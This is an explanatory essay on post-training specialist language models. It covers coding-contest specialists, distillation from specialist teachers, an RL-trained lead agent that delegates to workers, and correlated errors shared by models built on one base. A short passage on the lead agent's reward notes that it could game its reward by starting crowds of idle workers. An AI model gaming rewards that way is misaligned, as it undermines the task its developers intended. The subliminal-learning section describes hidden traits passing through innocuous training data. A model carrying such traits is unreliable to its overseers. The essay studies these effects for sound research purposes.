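*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, September 2026) describes two specialists made from Nvidia's Nemotron models. The small one, Nano-CC, uses 3 billion parameters for each token, and the large one, Ultra-CC, uses 55 billion. The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems with tests and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, to write worked solutions for training. They trained Nano-CC on 1.2 million of these solutions, going through them three times, and then applied reinforcement learning. They trained Ultra-CC on about 478,000, going through them once.

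The table gives scores for a single attempt. ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest problems.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Nemotron before specialising | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Large Nemotron before specialising | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
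| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Nano-CC nearly matched a general model that uses 18 times as many parameters per token, and beat it on the IOI problems. If both models generate about the same number of tokens, Nano-CC needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic.

However, GLM 5.2, a general model from a Chinese company, beat both specialists on all three tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had supplied their training text, beat both on two of the tests. Ultra-CC, which started from a stronger model than Nano-CC, also outscored it after far less specialist training.

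On the IOI 2025 problems, Nano-CC scored 291 points in a single attempt, more than the small Nemotron it was trained from scored in 200. The small Nemotron reached 272 when the researchers kept its best result on each part of each problem. Copying still helped a great deal after training, as Nano-CC scored 461 with 200 attempts of its own. *KARL*, the agent for knowledge tasks, had a similar advantage over repeated attempts by its base model.

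Ficek and colleagues then tuned Ultra-CC further for the 2026 olympiad. The system using this model scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' time limits, compared with 498.27 for the best human and a gold threshold of 361.12. The olympiad's organisers didn't supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Because the result is a comparison with people, we can't infer from it what the best general model would have scored with the same selection method.

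Both companies had commercial reasons to like their results. OpenAI sells access to general models, while Nvidia develops the Nemotron models and sells chips to companies that train their own. The single-attempt comparison left out the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Contest programming is unusually well suited to training a specialist model because there are two decades of old problems to train on and a computer can check every answer. A company that wants to train a model on its own contract disputes may have only a few hundred cases, and lawyers may disagree about who should have won them.

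### Training specialists and copying the result

A company can train specialists and then use them to train a single general model, which it can copy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained specialists from the same base model for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, programming agents and search agents. Each specialist received large amounts of reinforcement learning in its field, then generated training examples for the general model. DeepSeek reports that the general model was only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field, and that further reinforcement learning practically closed the gap.

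*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different way to pass on the skills, called on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes its own answer to a problem. At each token, the training software compares the student's probabilities for the next token with a specialist's and adjusts the student to bring them closer. Because the student writes the answer, it gets corrections in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which it would rarely see if it only copied finished solutions.

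The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the specialist's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The specialist gives them 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 50% each. D is then 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04, and it reaches 0 when the two agree. With several specialists, training minimises a weighted sum of these distances, so that the student follows the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the programming specialist on code.

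DeepSeek used more than ten specialists as teachers for one student model. It says this method avoids most of the performance loss from merging several models' weights or mixing all the tasks in one round of reinforcement learning. Neither account of the method gives the specialists' scores next to the student's, so outsiders can't check how much performance the student lost.

In this arrangement, the specialists are an intermediate step in making one final model. DeepSeek pays to train more than ten models, but customers use copies of only the final one, which can switch from a proof to a program within a conversation. This avoids leaving specialists idle, but shared errors remain a problem because all the copies have the same weights.

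### Training a lead agent to delegate

A model can also specialise in the lead agent's job. Anthropic's engineers improved delegation in their web research system by rewriting the instructions. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, changed the model's weights instead. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a lead agent that decides whether to split a job, how to split it and when to start workers.

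Only the lead agent learns during this training. The workers run on an earlier saved version of the model with fixed weights. If all the agents learned at once, it would be hard to tell how much each had contributed to the result, because a team can get the right answer even if one worker does its part badly, and can fail even if one does its part well.

The lead agent's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (workers started) + λ₂ × (share of parts finished) + (quality of the result)

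where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the engineers choose. Without the first term, the lead agent tends to settle into doing everything itself. With only the first and last, it can collect reward by starting crowds of workers with nothing useful to do, which the second term discourages. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that in the end only the result counted.

Training also limits the number of steps, but it favours parallel work because only the slowest of the workers running at once counts. Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start three workers, which need 5, 6 and 20 steps. That stage counts as 21 steps. If the lead agent splits the 20-step part evenly between two workers, the stage counts as 11. Splitting the 5-step part instead would not lower the count. This measure rewards dividing the work evenly, much in line with Amdahl's law.

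Moonshot reports that on broad web searches the team finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items without including wrong ones rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The step limit doesn't count the work that faster workers do in parallel, so a team may use many more tokens than the single agent, which could explain part of the higher score. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says the next version, K2.6, can direct up to 300 workers through 4,000 steps, but these figures don't show how much each extra worker adds.

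All of these figures come from Moonshot. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company in its collection that had publicly disclosed training a lead agent by reinforcement learning. It also says outsiders can't reproduce the training from what Moonshot has published.

A company can also train a small specialist to help a general model that it leaves unchanged. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes a search specialist trained this way. The specialist finds documents, and the general model answers questions from them. The specialist's reward is the general model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from an ordinary search. If the general model gets 60% of answers right with the ordinary results and 72% with the specialist's, the reward is 12 points. This method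 suits a company that rents the general model and so can't change its weights. When a better general model comes out, the company can keep the specialist, though it should check that it still improves the new model's answers.

### Training copies to stay different

Specialists usually do different jobs, but a company might also want several models that do the same job in different ways, so that they can debate or vote. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Subramaniam and colleagues started with several copies of one model and trained them separately. Some copies wrote answers and others criticised them. After the copies debated, the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct. They then trained each writer on its own answers that matched the majority's, and each critic on its own part in the discussions.

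Each copy learned from a different set of successes, so the group kept a variety of approaches. The group continued to improve over several rounds, whereas a single model trained repeatedly on its own output soon stopped improving and its answers became more alike.

Training each copy separately gives the copies a kind of variety that personas can't, because it changes their weights. But this method uses a majority vote as its training signal, so if most of the copies make the same mistake, they will train on it and the shared error will become harder to remove. A test or a set of known answers would prevent this, if available. The operator also has to store separate weights, or at least a separate adapter, for each copy.

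### Whether specialists fail differently

Similar errors can matter even when a company's specialists never vote on the same question, as when one handles contracts and another handles code. A weakness in a base model can survive in every specialist made from it, so they can all fail together. In Reid and colleagues' example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents all missed the same wording. Similar errors also matter directly when specialists review each other's work.

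*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) studies shared components by comparing how often several systems all fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.1% of good applicants. If all three actually reject 2%, the paper's measure is 2% divided by 0.1%, or 20.

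They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed and depended on how the developers had adapted it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) cites the study as support for the claim that sharing components makes systems exclude the same people. The mixed results suggest that sharing a base model can have this effect but doesn't always.

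Cohen and colleagues explain mathematically when separate training should help. A trained model can be wrong about a case because of chance events in training, such as its random starting weights, or because it could not have learned the right answer from the training data. Training separate models on the same data can correct the first kind of mistake in some of them, but not the second kind.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual but good work history, and the training data consist of 1,000 random applicants. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Every model trained on those data may then reject the whole group. With 3,000 applicants, the chance falls to 5%. Splitting the data can also help, because models that learn from separate samples are less likely to get the same applicant wrong. But if the total amount of data is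 fixed, each model gets less of it and is less accurate.

Specialists from one base model share most of their training data, because the base model is trained on far more data than is added later. In the earlier example, the 100 million tokens about insurance were less than a thousandth of 1% of DeepSeek-V3's training text. The added data can correct mistakes about insurance but will leave most other mistakes uncorrected.

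Specialists may also pass on tendencies that nobody can see in their training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named the effect subliminal learning. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The second model sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal and answer like a cat lover.

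Cloud and colleagues found the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and with a small Qwen model. It generally appeared only when the teacher and student had the same initial weights. Such models respond to training in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers can also become more like the teacher in other ways. A student with different initial weights would get much the same practice at number sequences but wouldn't pick up the teacher's preference for cats.

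The cause of subliminal learning is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters. If that is right, fine-tuning all of a model's weights might avoid it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models, so outsiders can't check this explanation for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

DeepSeek's specialists and the general model they taught came from the same base model, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues saw traits pass. That doesn't mean DeepSeek's general model acquired any unwanted traits, but removing suspicious examples from the training text might not have kept them out. Nano-CC is unrelated to the DeepSeek model it learned from, so hidden traits should pass less easily between them. Any model can still learn ordinary mistakes from another model's worked solutions.

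This evidence is indirect. Bommasani and colleagues studied systems that sort people or items into categories, and Cloud and colleagues studied preferences. Neither group measured how correlated the errors are between specialists made from a current large language model, such as one for contracts and one for code. DeepSeek's accounts of its specialists don't compare their errors either.

A company with several specialists could measure how many errors they share by giving them and their base model the same questions, some from outside all their specialities and some from areas where their work overlaps. If the specialists mostly fail on questions that the base model also gets wrong, training them separately has added skills without removing the shared weaknesses, and a reviewer with a different base model would be more useful than another specialist.
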